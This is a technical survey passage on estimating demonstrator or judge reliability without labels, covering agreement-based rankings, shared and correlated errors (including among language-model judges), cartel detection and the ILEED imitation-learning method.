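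The sign can also be hard to estimate when the average is only slightly positive. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 people answering 10,000 questions, each answering about a quarter of them. Two people had a reliability of 0.9, two had −0.9, and the other 46 had tiny positive reliabilities that added up to 1. The clearest agreements show that the four extreme people form two opposing pairs, but only the weak evidence from the other 46 shows which pair is the reliable one. Bonald and Combes's algorithm finds the sign by adding up each person's agreements with everyone else. The largest error in anyone's estimated reliability averaged 0.06 for this algorithm and 0.39 for a version of EM. When the 46 small reliabilities added up to about 7 instead, both methods had errors below 0.05.

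### Using every pair at once

A group of 20 demonstrators has 190 pairs, and using all of them gives steadier results than relying on one set of three demonstrators. Parisi and colleagues arrange the pairs in a matrix. Their version also drops the assumptions that both answers are right equally often and that each person is equally accurate whichever answer is right.

The ranking uses balanced accuracy, π, which is the average of a person's accuracy when +1 is right and their accuracy when −1 is right. The difference from ordinary accuracy matters when one action is rarely right. If drivers should brake in 5% of states, someone who never brakes has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

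Instead of raw agreement, the matrix contains covariances, which measure how far two people's choices vary together after allowing for how often each person takes each action. For two different people,

covariance of i and j = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²),

where b is the share of states in which +1 is right minus the share in which −1 is right. Each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, apart from the common factor 1 − b². Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one. A single eigenvector, a list with one number per person, generates all of it, and these numbers are proportional to 2π − 1. Sorting them ranks the demonstrators, again up to a reversal.

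A person's covariance with themselves does not follow the product rule, so Parisi and colleagues replace the diagonal entries of the matrix with values inferred from the other entries. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this only requires solving a set of linear equations.

Because b is unknown, the covariances fix the ratios between people's values of 2π − 1 but not their level. Three-way patterns can supply the level. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove this for three automated judges that each give a yes-or-no verdict on whether an AI agent has succeeded. Let p be the share of cases in which "yes" is right. Let c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ be the covariances, and let T be the average product of the three judges' deviations from their own average verdicts. It follows from their formulas that

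T² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)).

If the left side is 2.25, for example, p is either 0.2 or 0.8. If we assume that every judge is better than chance, we can tell which value is correct and then work out the judges' error rates. This result holds only if the judges' errors are independent given the case and the right verdict.

The error in Parisi and colleagues' eigenvector shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving the error takes four times as many items. They simulated 100 classifiers, programs that each assign one of two labels to an item, with balanced accuracies spread between 30% and 80%. With 600 unlabelled items, the method ranked the best classifier first in at least 80% of runs and among the top five in more than 99%. An observer with labels for all 600 items would also sometimes pick the wrong classifier.

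Larger groups also allow a check on the assumptions. With three demonstrators, almost any set of agreements has a solution. With four, the product rule requires that

q₁₂q₃₄ = q₁₃q₂₄ = q₁₄q₂₃,

because each side equals θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄. For larger groups, we can check whether one eigenvector accounts for most of the matrix. In Romney and colleagues' test with 41 students, the largest eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern one eigenvector explains, was 13.95 and the next was 2.71.

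Parisi and colleagues applied their method to 33 machine-learning programs on 17 real datasets. On some datasets, the programs' errors were roughly independent, and one eigenvector accounted for more than 80% of the corrected matrix. In a group of datasets on which many programs did little better than chance, one eigenvector accounted for 51% on average. On others, many programs made identical errors. Even a good fit to the product rule doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking, because agreement that comes from shared mistakes can be mistaken for skill.

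### More than two actions

With more than two actions, the result depends on how people err. The simplest assumption is that each demonstrator has a single accuracy and spreads their errors evenly over all the wrong actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, show that the three-person formula still works after an adjustment for chance. If two people with accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ choose among k actions, then

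((k − 1) / k) × (share of matching choices − 1/k) = (pᵢ − 1/k)(pⱼ − 1/k).

The right side is again a product of one number per person, so three people are enough to find the size of each number. Zhang and colleagues determine the sign by assuming that the average accuracy is above 1/k, which is only about 3% in a chess position with 30 legal moves.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) remove even this assumption in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. They prove that if there are at least three options, errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, and at least three people have accuracies that differ from chance (1/k for k options), then unlabelled answers determine everyone's accuracy, including whether it is above or below chance. This works because, with three or more options, people who are usually wrong scatter their errors across different answers. With only two, they tend to give the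 same wrong answer, so their agreement looks just like that of people who are usually right.

For example, suppose three people with equal accuracy choose among three actions. Each pair agrees 39.3% of the time whether their accuracy is 53.3% or 13.3%. But all three choose the same action in 17.7% of states in the first case and 16.5% in the second. An observer would need several thousand shared states to detect this difference reliably. The difference also depends on the errors being evenly spread between the two wrong actions. If all the errors in each state are the same wrong action, there are effectively two options again and the reversal returns.

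Rozza and colleagues used this model to combine the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions. Weighting the models by reliabilities inferred from agreement gave the right answer 76.9% of the time, about as often as weights fitted to labelled questions. They also warn against counting only the answers that someone actually gave as the possible options. If two models answer a question and the observer counts two options, the models must have disagreed, so their answers are no longer independent. In chess, this is a reason to count all the legal moves, not just those in the records.

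Dawid and Skene's full model allows a person to make some errors more often than others. Each person has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for every possible right answer. For example, a cautious driver might brake in 30% of the states where they should hold their speed, but almost never accelerate where they should brake. The matrix only makes sense if actions keep their meaning across states. Braking does, but a particular king move in one chess position has no counterpart in most others.

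To estimate these matrices, Zhang and colleagues divide people into three groups and count how often each combination of answers from the three groups occurs. They split the resulting three-way table (a tensor) into one component for each possible right answer. The components are unlabelled, so with three actions there are six ways to match them up. The researchers choose one by assuming that, within each group, the right answer is on average more common than any particular wrong one.

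Three-way tables need a lot of data. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, show that tables for pairs of people can be enough if, for every action, someone in the group takes it almost only where it is right. This can be a different person for each action. A weaker condition, roughly that people's patterns of error are varied enough, also suffices but requires a slower algorithm. This method, too, leaves the names of the actions undetermined. People don't all need to face the same situations, as long as each person shares enough of them with others.

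A confusion matrix doesn't by itself produce a ranking. If one driver is better at knowing when to brake and another at knowing when to accelerate, the observer has to decide which errors matter more.

Most tests on real data check only whether the methods recover the right answers, because nobody knows how reliable the workers are. Bonald and Combes prove that the best way to combine independent answers to balanced yes-or-no questions is a vote that gives each person a weight of ln((1 + θ) / (1 − θ)). Anna's weight would be 2.2, David's 1.4 and Ben's 0.4, so Anna would outvote the other two combined. Poor estimates of reliability distort these weights and can therefore make the vote choose the wrong answer.

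The results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues' method made fewer errors than a simple majority vote on each of five datasets labelled by online workers. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was wrong 7.1% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the majority vote. Bonald and Combes's algorithm was wrong 38% of the time on the same task, but on ratings of web pages it reduced the error rate from 14% to 3%. Workers had labelled only about 6% of the 800 sentence pairs on average. If they had chosen sentence pairs at random, any two workers would have had about three in common, far too few to measure their agreement.

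### From answers to demonstrations

The same mathematics applies if several demonstrators face the same states and each state has one right action. However, it ranks them by accuracy, which is only part of skill. The formula counts every shared state equally, whereas a demonstrator's total reward depends on how much each mistake reduces it. A driver who makes few mistakes, all at pedestrian crossings, could have a higher θ than one who makes many harmless ones.

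Successive states in a demonstration also resemble each other, so 10,000 frames from one drive contain much less information than 10,000 separate questions. A robot arm's movements vary continuously, so two demonstrators almost never take exactly the same action. Parisi and colleagues expected a similar matrix method to work for continuous answers but did not develop one.

A more basic difficulty is that several actions may be equally good. Suppose this is true in half the states, and that everyone picks at random there. This halves every q, which multiplies every estimated θ by about 0.71. The demonstrators' order and the ratios between their estimates stay the same, but each estimate is too low.

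Personal taste distorts the ranking more. For example, three perfect players might face positions of which half have one best move and half have two equally good ones. When two moves are equally good, two of the players always prefer the same one, while the third picks at random. These two agree everywhere, so their q is 1, and each has a q of 0.5 with the third player. The formula gives the first two a reliability of 1 and the third a reliability of 0.5, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75%, although all three play perfectly. Romney and colleagues warn that their model applies to shared beliefs and not to individual preferences, but the two are hard to distinguish in recorded behaviour.

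Demonstrators also influence which states they reach, whereas the crowdsourcing models assume that whether someone answers a question doesn't depend on the right answer or their ability. In the chess example, Anna reaches position B more often than Ben. This matters when people's accuracy differs between states, and it can vary a lot. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three automated judges of web-browsing agents, in which the judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

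The effect can be large enough to turn a ranking upside down. Suppose that in easy positions Anna, David and Ben have their usual reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, while in hard positions Anna's falls to 0.3 and David's to 0.2. Ben never gets as far as the hard positions. Anna and David have only hard positions in common, so their agreement is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Each of them shares only easy positions with Ben, so their agreements with him are still 0.16 and 0.12. The formula now gives these reliabilities:

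| Player | Easy positions | Hard positions | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| David | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0.2 | None played | 0.57 |

The formula ranks Ben first, although both of the other players are more accurate than he is in every position he has played. Each q is correct for the positions it comes from, but the formula assumes Anna is equally reliable in both of her comparisons. The product rule cannot detect this error with only three players. Ameur and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their three-judge result separately to each kind of run. The equivalent here would be to compare all three players on the same positions, which requires enough positions that all three have reached.

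## What shared errors do to the ranking

Ranking by agreement relies on demonstrators making independent errors, as well as on comparing everyone on the same positions. Two demonstrators who tend to make the same mistakes agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, and the three-person formula counts the extra agreement as skill.

Suppose a fourth player, Emma, is right 70% of the time, which gives her a reliability θ of 0.4. We number the players in order of reliability: Anna (0.8), David (0.6), Emma (0.4) and Ben (0.2). If their errors were independent, Emma and Ben would agree in 54% of positions, and q₃₄ would be 0.08. But they have picked up the same misconceptions from the same coach, so they agree in 75% of positions and q₃₄ is 0.50. Their accuracy is unchanged, and they agree with Anna and David as often as before.

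| q | David | Emma | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| David | | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Emma | | | 0.50 |

For Anna, Emma and Ben, the formula gives

θ₁² = q₁₃q₁₄ / q₃₄ = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.1024,

so Anna's estimated reliability is 0.32. Emma's is 0.32 / 0.32 = 1.0 and Ben's is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Emma appears to be perfect, and Anna, the best player, comes last.

Even a much weaker dependence can distort the ranking. Emma overtakes Anna once q₃₄ exceeds 0.16, when Emma and Ben agree in 58% of positions instead of 54%.

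### Checking the product rule with four players

David's records reveal that something is wrong. With David and Emma as comparison partners, Anna's estimate is 0.8, but with Emma and Ben it is 0.32. The product rule for four people, q₁₂q₃₄ = q₁₃q₂₄ = q₁₄q₂₃, puts this conflict into a single test:

- q₁₂q₃₄ = 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.24
- q₁₃q₂₄ = 0.32 × 0.12 = 0.0384
- q₁₄q₂₃ = 0.16 × 0.24 = 0.0384

With independent errors, all three products would be 0.0384. Statisticians call these equalities tetrad constraints. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) describes how the hidden causes determine which equalities fail. If one cause lies behind all four variables, all three products are equal. If there are two causes with two variables each, exactly one equality holds. Here, that equality separates Anna and David from Emma and Ben.

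The test does not show which pair has the shared errors. The product q₁₂q₃₄ is too large, but the excess could come from either factor. The following two accounts give the same probability to every combination of choices by the four players:

| True reliability | If Emma and Ben share errors | If Anna and David share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| David | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Emma | 0.4 | 1.0 |
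| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Anna is better than David and Emma is better than Ben in both accounts. The records don't show which pair is better.

Adding a fifth player does not always reveal which players share errors. Suppose this player is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the others. Every set of four that includes both Emma and Ben now fails the test, and every set with only one of them passes. Emma and Ben may share errors, but the records fit equally well if Emma is never wrong and the three players other than Emma and Ben all imitate a teacher who is right 70% of the time.

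Passing the test is weak reassurance too. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* points out that all three equalities also hold when three of the variables have one cause and the fourth has another, however the two causes are related. A group of three students who share a coach and one outsider would therefore pass.

The test also needs enough data. By a large-sample approximation, about 70 shared positions would usually be enough to detect the dependence in the example. If q₃₄ were 0.17, just enough to put Emma ahead of Anna, the test would need about 1,000.

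With graded ratings or continuous movements, the tetrad test can fail even when nobody shares errors. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) warns that the classical test relies on a linear model. This is harmless when each position has two possible actions and one hidden right answer, because covariances then follow the product rule whenever errors are independent.

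### Groups with a target of their own

Parisi and colleagues extend the problem to cases where some of the classifiers form a cartel. Its members try to match a shared target instead of the truth, and they make independent errors in matching it. The cartel is meant to represent a malicious group, but the same equations also describe students who faithfully reproduce their coach's answers.

Let φ be how reliably a member follows the cartel's target, and let τ be the reliability of the target itself, both on the same scale as θ. If both answers are right equally often, the results of Parisi and colleagues reduce to three cases:

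- two honest people: q = θᵢθⱼ
- an honest person and a cartel member: q = θᵢτφⱼ
- two cartel members: q = φᵢφⱼ

Parisi and colleagues prove that the cartel adds a second eigenvector to the one that otherwise generates the matrix of agreements, and they conjecture that k independent cartels would add k eigenvectors.

If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, τ is 0 and each group has its own eigenvector. The eigenvalue is the sum of the members' θ² for the honest group and the sum of the members' φ² for the cartel. As long as the honest sum is larger, the leading eigenvector gives every cartel member a score of zero, so the cartel doesn't affect how the honest members are ranked. In simulations with 100 classifiers, 33 of them in a cartel, the method ranked the best classifier first in at least 80% of runs. A vote weighted by the eigenvector remained nearly perfect with a 20% cartel,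 while a simple majority vote did much worse. All the methods failed once the cartel was large enough.

How closely a cartel's members follow their target matters as much as how many there are. Suppose 67 honest people are right 80% of the time, so each has a θ of 0.6, and 33 cartel members match their target 95% of the time, so each has a φ of 0.9. The sum of θ² over the honest people is 67 × 0.36 = 24.1, and the sum of φ² over the cartel is 33 × 0.81 = 26.7. The leading eigenvector then belongs to the cartel, even though two thirds of the group are honest.

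An observer who finds two such groups cannot tell from the agreements which one is right, because swapping the truth and the target turns the honest people into the cartel and leaves every q the same. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) therefore adds outside information after its algorithm has split annotators into two groups. It assumes either that most annotators are honest or that a particular annotator is trustworthy. The second assumption can work even when most annotators are adversaries, but it amounts to a quality label for one person.

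The algorithm can also overlook a group whose members agree on only a few wrong answers. In one simulation, adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on some items and behaved like ordinary annotators on the rest. When they did this on only a few items, the algorithm put everyone in the same group.

### A habit that everyone shares

If the whole group follows the same target, the second eigenvector disappears. Each pair's agreement is then φᵢφⱼ, which has the same form as θᵢθⱼ. The data therefore pass every test of the product rule, but the method ranks people by how closely they follow the shared target rather than the truth.

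Shared errors can leave the ranking intact. Suppose the shared habit is right 80% of the time, so τ is 0.6, and people depart from it only through random slips. Everyone's true reliability is then 0.6 times the estimate, so the order and the ratios are correct and only the levels are too high. If the habit were right less than half the time, the order would be reversed.

It does more harm when somebody knows better. Consider a chess club with three members who follow its habits and one who always finds the right move:

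| Player | Matches the club's habit | Estimated θ | True θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First follower | 95% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Second follower | 90% | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Third follower | 85% | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Expert | 80% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The expert departs from the habit in the 20% of positions where the habit is wrong. The method treats these departures as random mistakes, so it ranks the expert last. All three products in the four-way test equal 0.3024. More records from the same club would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

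### How demonstrators come to share errors

The most obvious source of shared errors is a common teacher. If one driving instructor teaches pupils to brake too late, those pupils form a group with the same error among a larger set of drivers. If the recordings include only that instructor's pupils, late braking becomes the norm.

Control equipment can also cause shared errors. Operators who steer a robot arm with a joystick that responds slowly may all overshoot in the same places. If some operators use the joystick and others guide the arm by hand, their demonstrations will form two clusters of agreement, one for each method. But if everyone uses the joystick, the recordings provide no way to distinguish its effects from good technique.

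Copying is a special case in which one demonstrator tries to match another's behaviour. A novice who imitates a colleague reproduces the colleague's slips as well as their beliefs, so the two can agree very often even if neither is skilled.

Demonstrators who have never met can also make correlated errors, because some states are harder than others. Suppose two people are always right in the easy half of the states and guess in the hard half. Each is right 75% of the time, so θ is 0.5 and independent errors would give a q of 0.25. But they always agree in the easy states and agree only by chance in the hard ones, so their q is 0.5.

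Differences in difficulty can also reverse a ranking. Compare three people like this with a steady person who is right 80% of the time in every state. The steady person's q with each of the others is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The formula gives the steady person √(0.3 × 0.3 / 0.5) = 0.42 and the others 0.71, so the most accurate of the four ranks last. The four-way test does not detect the error, because all three products are 0.15. If difficulty instead reduced everyone's θ by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct and only the estimated levels would be wrong.

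Parisi and colleagues note that very easy items, on which everyone agrees, and very hard ones, on which everyone guesses, do not help to rank people. Their method does not account for this, and they leave doing so to later work.

### Measured error correlations among language models

Language models increasingly take both roles in this problem, as developers train new models on the outputs of existing ones and use models to judge outputs. Researchers can measure how far the models' errors depend on each other by testing them on questions with known answers.

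The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for the company. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct, and more accurate models scored too low.

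Fifteen models tested on Colombian law shared even more of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Rozza and colleagues' proof that the ranking cannot be reversed requires evenly spread errors, so it does not apply to models like these.

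Correlated errors also reduce the amount of evidence in a group's verdict. By a standard approximation, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

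The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. But the study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the items were chosen because people disagreed about them, so some of the models' shared errors may be different readings of ambiguous sentences.

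Newer and more accurate models share more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time. Adjusting for how difficult each item was for the small models barely changed the correlations among the leading models.

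Shared errors can make judges look more skilled than they are. If three judges have an accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56, each pair would agree on 93.5% of items. The three-person formula would then give an estimated accuracy of about 97%, which implies less than half their true error rate. Comparisons between different kinds of judges are safer because the average error correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07.

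Models also share errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A method that works for a human crowd, whose errors are only weakly correlated, may therefore fail for a group of models.

A single average can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on items where judges with a particular bias had favoured the wrong response, the majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, making the judges appear more independent.

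### Methods that allow for dependence

One approach is to find the groups and then compare people only across them. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) do this in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*. They assume that each classifier depends on the truth through one hidden source, like an unobserved teacher, and that these sources err independently. For each pair of classifiers, their method adds up the violations of the product rule over all the sets of four that contain the pair. Pairs with high totals probably have the same teacher, and a clustering algorithm sorts everyone into groups. In the chess example, a correct grouping would rule out any trio with both Emma and Ben, and the remaining trios would give the right reliabilities. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not identifiable in general. The model also assumes that the truth is what connects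 the groups, which is in doubt when there are two rival targets.

*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach from yes-or-no answers to continuous scores. It also assumes that each score is a linear function of its hidden source plus random noise, and that the scores follow bell curves with a different average for each of the two possible truths. Human movements would have to satisfy similar conditions before the method could rank robot operators.

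Another approach models the dependence between each pair of judges directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics in which each pair has a coupling that makes agreement more or less likely. The paper proves that a method that assumes independence can keep making errors however many judges it uses. In its example, every judge is right more often than not, but when the right answer is "yes", their votes are strongly coupled, so most of them sometimes vote "no" together. A method that assumes independence treats this as overwhelming evidence for "no". A method that includes the couplings can still correctly answer "yes", because only "yes" items produce such a strong consensus in either direction.

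With six language models as judges, the most flexible version was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. The figures were 79% and 72% on toxic comments, and 68% and 61% on summaries. This version assumes that all dependence comes from pairs and follows the same pattern for every item with the same right answer. These tests, too, measure only the accuracy of the recovered answers, not of the ranking of the judges.

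Kohli found that accuracy-weighted voting and the Dawid-Skene model closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers. Both methods assume independent errors, so this result is consistent with the gains from modelling dependence between errors.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates quality from other features that influence many judges at once, such as response length. For continuous scores, it proves that the data can determine these hidden factors if they are independent and affect the judges in sufficiently distinct ways. The data don't show what each factor represents or which direction is positive, so the method still has to decide which one is quality. By default, it chooses the factor responsible for the most shared variation.

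Zhao and colleagues' method had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, and one of its two versions was the most accurate on five of six classification and preference datasets. But on one preference dataset, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other only 54.3%, which was worse than the 63.4% from simply averaging the judges' scores. The method's default rule for finding quality would fail for the cartel of 33 that outweighed 67 honest people, because the cartel's target causes more of the shared variation than the truth does. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly, or using a small set of items that people have rated.

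## Actions around a common best policy, and the need for overlapping states

Shared mistakes distort a ranking because they follow a pattern. ILEED, a method by Beliaev and colleagues, assumes that everyone aims at the same best policy and departs from it only by choosing at random, so mistakes have no pattern. It estimates both the best policy and each demonstrator's expertise.

In any state, the probabilities of demonstrator i's actions are

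πᵢ = ρᵢπ* + (1 − ρᵢ)u,

where π* is the best policy, u gives every available action the same probability, and ρᵢ is expertise on the scale that put Anna at 0.8 in the first chess example. ILEED searches for the policy and the levels of expertise that together make the recorded actions most probable, a principle called maximum likelihood.

### Ratios without a scale

Subtracting u from both sides gives

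πᵢ − u = ρᵢ(π* − u).

Each person's departure from random choice is therefore their expertise multiplied by the same unknown list of numbers, π* − u. Dividing one person's departure by another's cancels the list and leaves the ratio of their expertise.

Suppose Anna and Emma have both often played position C, which offers four moves. Anna chooses them with probabilities (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and Emma with probabilities (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). Random choice would give each move a probability of 0.25, so Anna's departure from random choice is (0.60, −0.20, −0.20, −0.20) and Emma's is (0.30, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10). Anna's departure is double Emma's, so Anna has twice the expertise.

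If the best policy always plays the first move, Anna's level is 0.8 and Emma's is 0.4. But the best policy might be (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Anna's level would then be 1, and Emma's would be 0.5, because half of 0.85 plus half of 0.25 is 0.55. Both accounts predict the same recordings, as does every account in between. Anna's level cannot be below 0.8, because the best policy would then need negative probabilities for the other three moves.

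This comparison needs only two people, whereas ranking by agreement needs three. The order also cannot be reversed, but only because expertise in the model cannot be negative, which amounts to assuming that everyone leans towards good play.

With three or more actions, an observer can partly check the model by testing whether players' departures from random choice are proportional to each other, as the model requires, but with only two, any two players who favour the same action pass this test.

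ILEED uses a different version of the model for robot movements because they vary continuously. Everyone's movements centre on those of the best policy, but a demonstrator's spread is the best policy's spread divided by ρ. Two operators with spreads of 2 and 4 millimetres could have levels of 1 and 0.5 if the best policy had a spread of 2 millimetres, or 0.1 and 0.05 if it had a spread of 0.2 millimetres. The ratio between their levels is again fixed, but here the levels can be arbitrarily low.

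### An action that the best policy never takes

Separating a known component of a mixture from an unknown one is a standard problem in statistics. In ILEED, the known component is random choice and the unknown one is the best policy. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that the proportions are not identifiable in general, because one can always move some of the known component into the unknown one and adjust the proportions to match. The second account of Anna and Emma moves some of the random choice into the best policy in this way.

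The usual remedy is to assume that the unknown ingredient contains none of the known one. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives the formula that follows from this assumption. It divides the observed probability of each outcome by the known ingredient's probability of that outcome, and the smallest result is the known ingredient's share. In position C, the assumption means that the best policy gives at least one of the four moves zero probability. Such a move is an anchor behaviour, because only poor play produces it.

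Anna's smallest ratio is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, so she chooses at random 20% of the time and her level is 0.8. Emma's is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, so her level is 0.4, and the scale is now fixed.

This calculation uses rare actions, so it needs plenty of data. After 50 visits to position C, there is about a one in five chance that Anna has left at least one of the three poorer moves unplayed. The smallest observed frequency would then be zero, and taking it at face value would make her look perfect.

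The recordings cannot confirm the assumption. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) points out that conditions of this kind cannot be tested directly because they concern the hidden ingredients. Someone who knows chess can be sure that a strong player would never give away a queen for nothing, but anyone who doesn't know the rules would need to be told, and that information would be a quality label for an action.

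### Overlap and chains of overlap

The ratio between Anna and Emma came from a position they had both played. Suppose instead that Anna plays only position C and Emma plays only position D, where her probabilities are (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15). The best policies in C and D are separate unknowns, so they don't cancel. Anna's level could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1 and Emma's from 0.4 to 1. Their ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.5, so either player could be better.

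If the best policy is known to avoid at least one action in every state, each person's skill level can be worked out from their own recordings, so people don't need to have visited the same states. Otherwise, comparing them depends on states they share.

People can still be compared indirectly if each person's expertise is the same in every state. Suppose Emma plays both positions and Ben plays only D, where he chooses the four moves with probabilities (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20). Emma's departures from random choice in D are twice Ben's, and Anna's in C are twice Emma's. Anna therefore has four times Ben's expertise, although the two have never played the same position. A longer chain works the same way, as long as every neighbouring pair shares a state where the best policy differs from random choice. If all four moves in D were equally good and everyone picked among them at random, comparing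 Emma with Ben there would mean dividing zero by zero. A chain also fails if it runs through someone who always chooses at random.

Errors accumulate along a chain. If each player visited each of their positions 100 times, the estimated ratio of Anna to Emma would be 2, with a standard error of about 0.35. The estimated ratio of Anna to Ben would be 4, with a much larger standard error of about 2.3 because Emma and Ben both play D almost at random. With 10,000 visits, both standard errors would be ten times smaller.

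*Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) proves that agreement alone, on yes-or-no questions, identifies workers' skills only if shared tasks connect everyone and the connections include a loop with an odd number of people, such as a triangle. In a chain of three, agreement gives the products of neighbours' skills, θ₁θ₂ and θ₂θ₃. These determine the ratio between the skills of the two people at the ends, but not how either compares with the person in the middle. ILEED's model can compare all three because it uses how often each person takes each action. But it needs many observations of people in the same state, or in states similar enough to treat as the same, while the agreement method needs only one action from each person in each state.

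A chain of comparisons can give the wrong order if expertise varies between states. Suppose Anna's expertise is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2 in both positions, but Emma's is 0.7 in C and 0.1 in D. In C, Anna appears 1.14 times as skilled as Emma, and in D, Emma appears half as skilled as Ben. Multiplying the two ratios gives Anna 0.57 times Ben's expertise, when she has four times as much.

### When expertise varies between states

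Even complete overlap would not be enough to tell who is more skilled if expertise could vary freely between states. The recordings would then give only the ratio of the demonstrators' expertise in each state, with a separate unknown scale for each. Suppose Emma's level is half of Anna's in one position, Anna's is half of Emma's in another, and the higher level in each position could be 0.8 or 1. Anna would average 0.70 and Emma 0.65 if Anna's higher level were 1 and Emma's were 0.8, but the averages would be reversed if those two levels were swapped.

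ILEED reduces this freedom by giving each state and each demonstrator an embedding, a short list of numbers. A state's embedding represents how much each of several hidden skills matters there, and a demonstrator's represents how good they are at each skill. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a score x, which the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns into a level between 0 and 1. If two states call for the same skills, evidence about a demonstrator in one also applies to the other.

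The paper's main theoretical result, Lemma 3.4, gives conditions under which the best policy is the unique best fit to the data. It assumes that the state embeddings are known, that every demonstrator visits every state, and that the best policy is among those the method considers. Each state's embedding must also be a weighted sum of the embeddings of other states. Finally, any rescaling of everyone's level in that state must make the levels inconsistent with the weighted sum, even if the levels in the other states are rescaled too.

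The proof starts from the fact that any rival policy must reproduce every demonstrator's action probabilities. In each state, a rival can therefore only be a sharper or noisier version of the best policy, with every demonstrator's level changed by the same factor. The weighted sums restrict those factors, and each additional demonstrator adds another equation the factors must satisfy. Knowing the best policy also determines the exact levels in every state where that policy differs from random choice.

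The lemma does not apply if each person's expertise is the same in every state. All the embeddings could then be identical, and every equation would still hold if all the expertise levels were multiplied by the same factor. Constant expertise makes chains of comparison possible, but it does not determine the common scale.

Beliaev and colleagues illustrate the method with three states and three actions. The probabilities below are for the three actions in order.

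| State | Embedding | Best policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Middle | (1, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Last | (0, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

With enough data, ILEED can recover the best policy in all three states. It gives demonstrator 1 the embedding (50, −1.79), which corresponds to a level of almost exactly 1 in the first state and about 0.14 in the last. Demonstrator 2 has the same numbers in reverse order. Ordinary imitation (behavioural cloning) averages the two demonstrators, so it plays the first action in the first state only 60% of the time.

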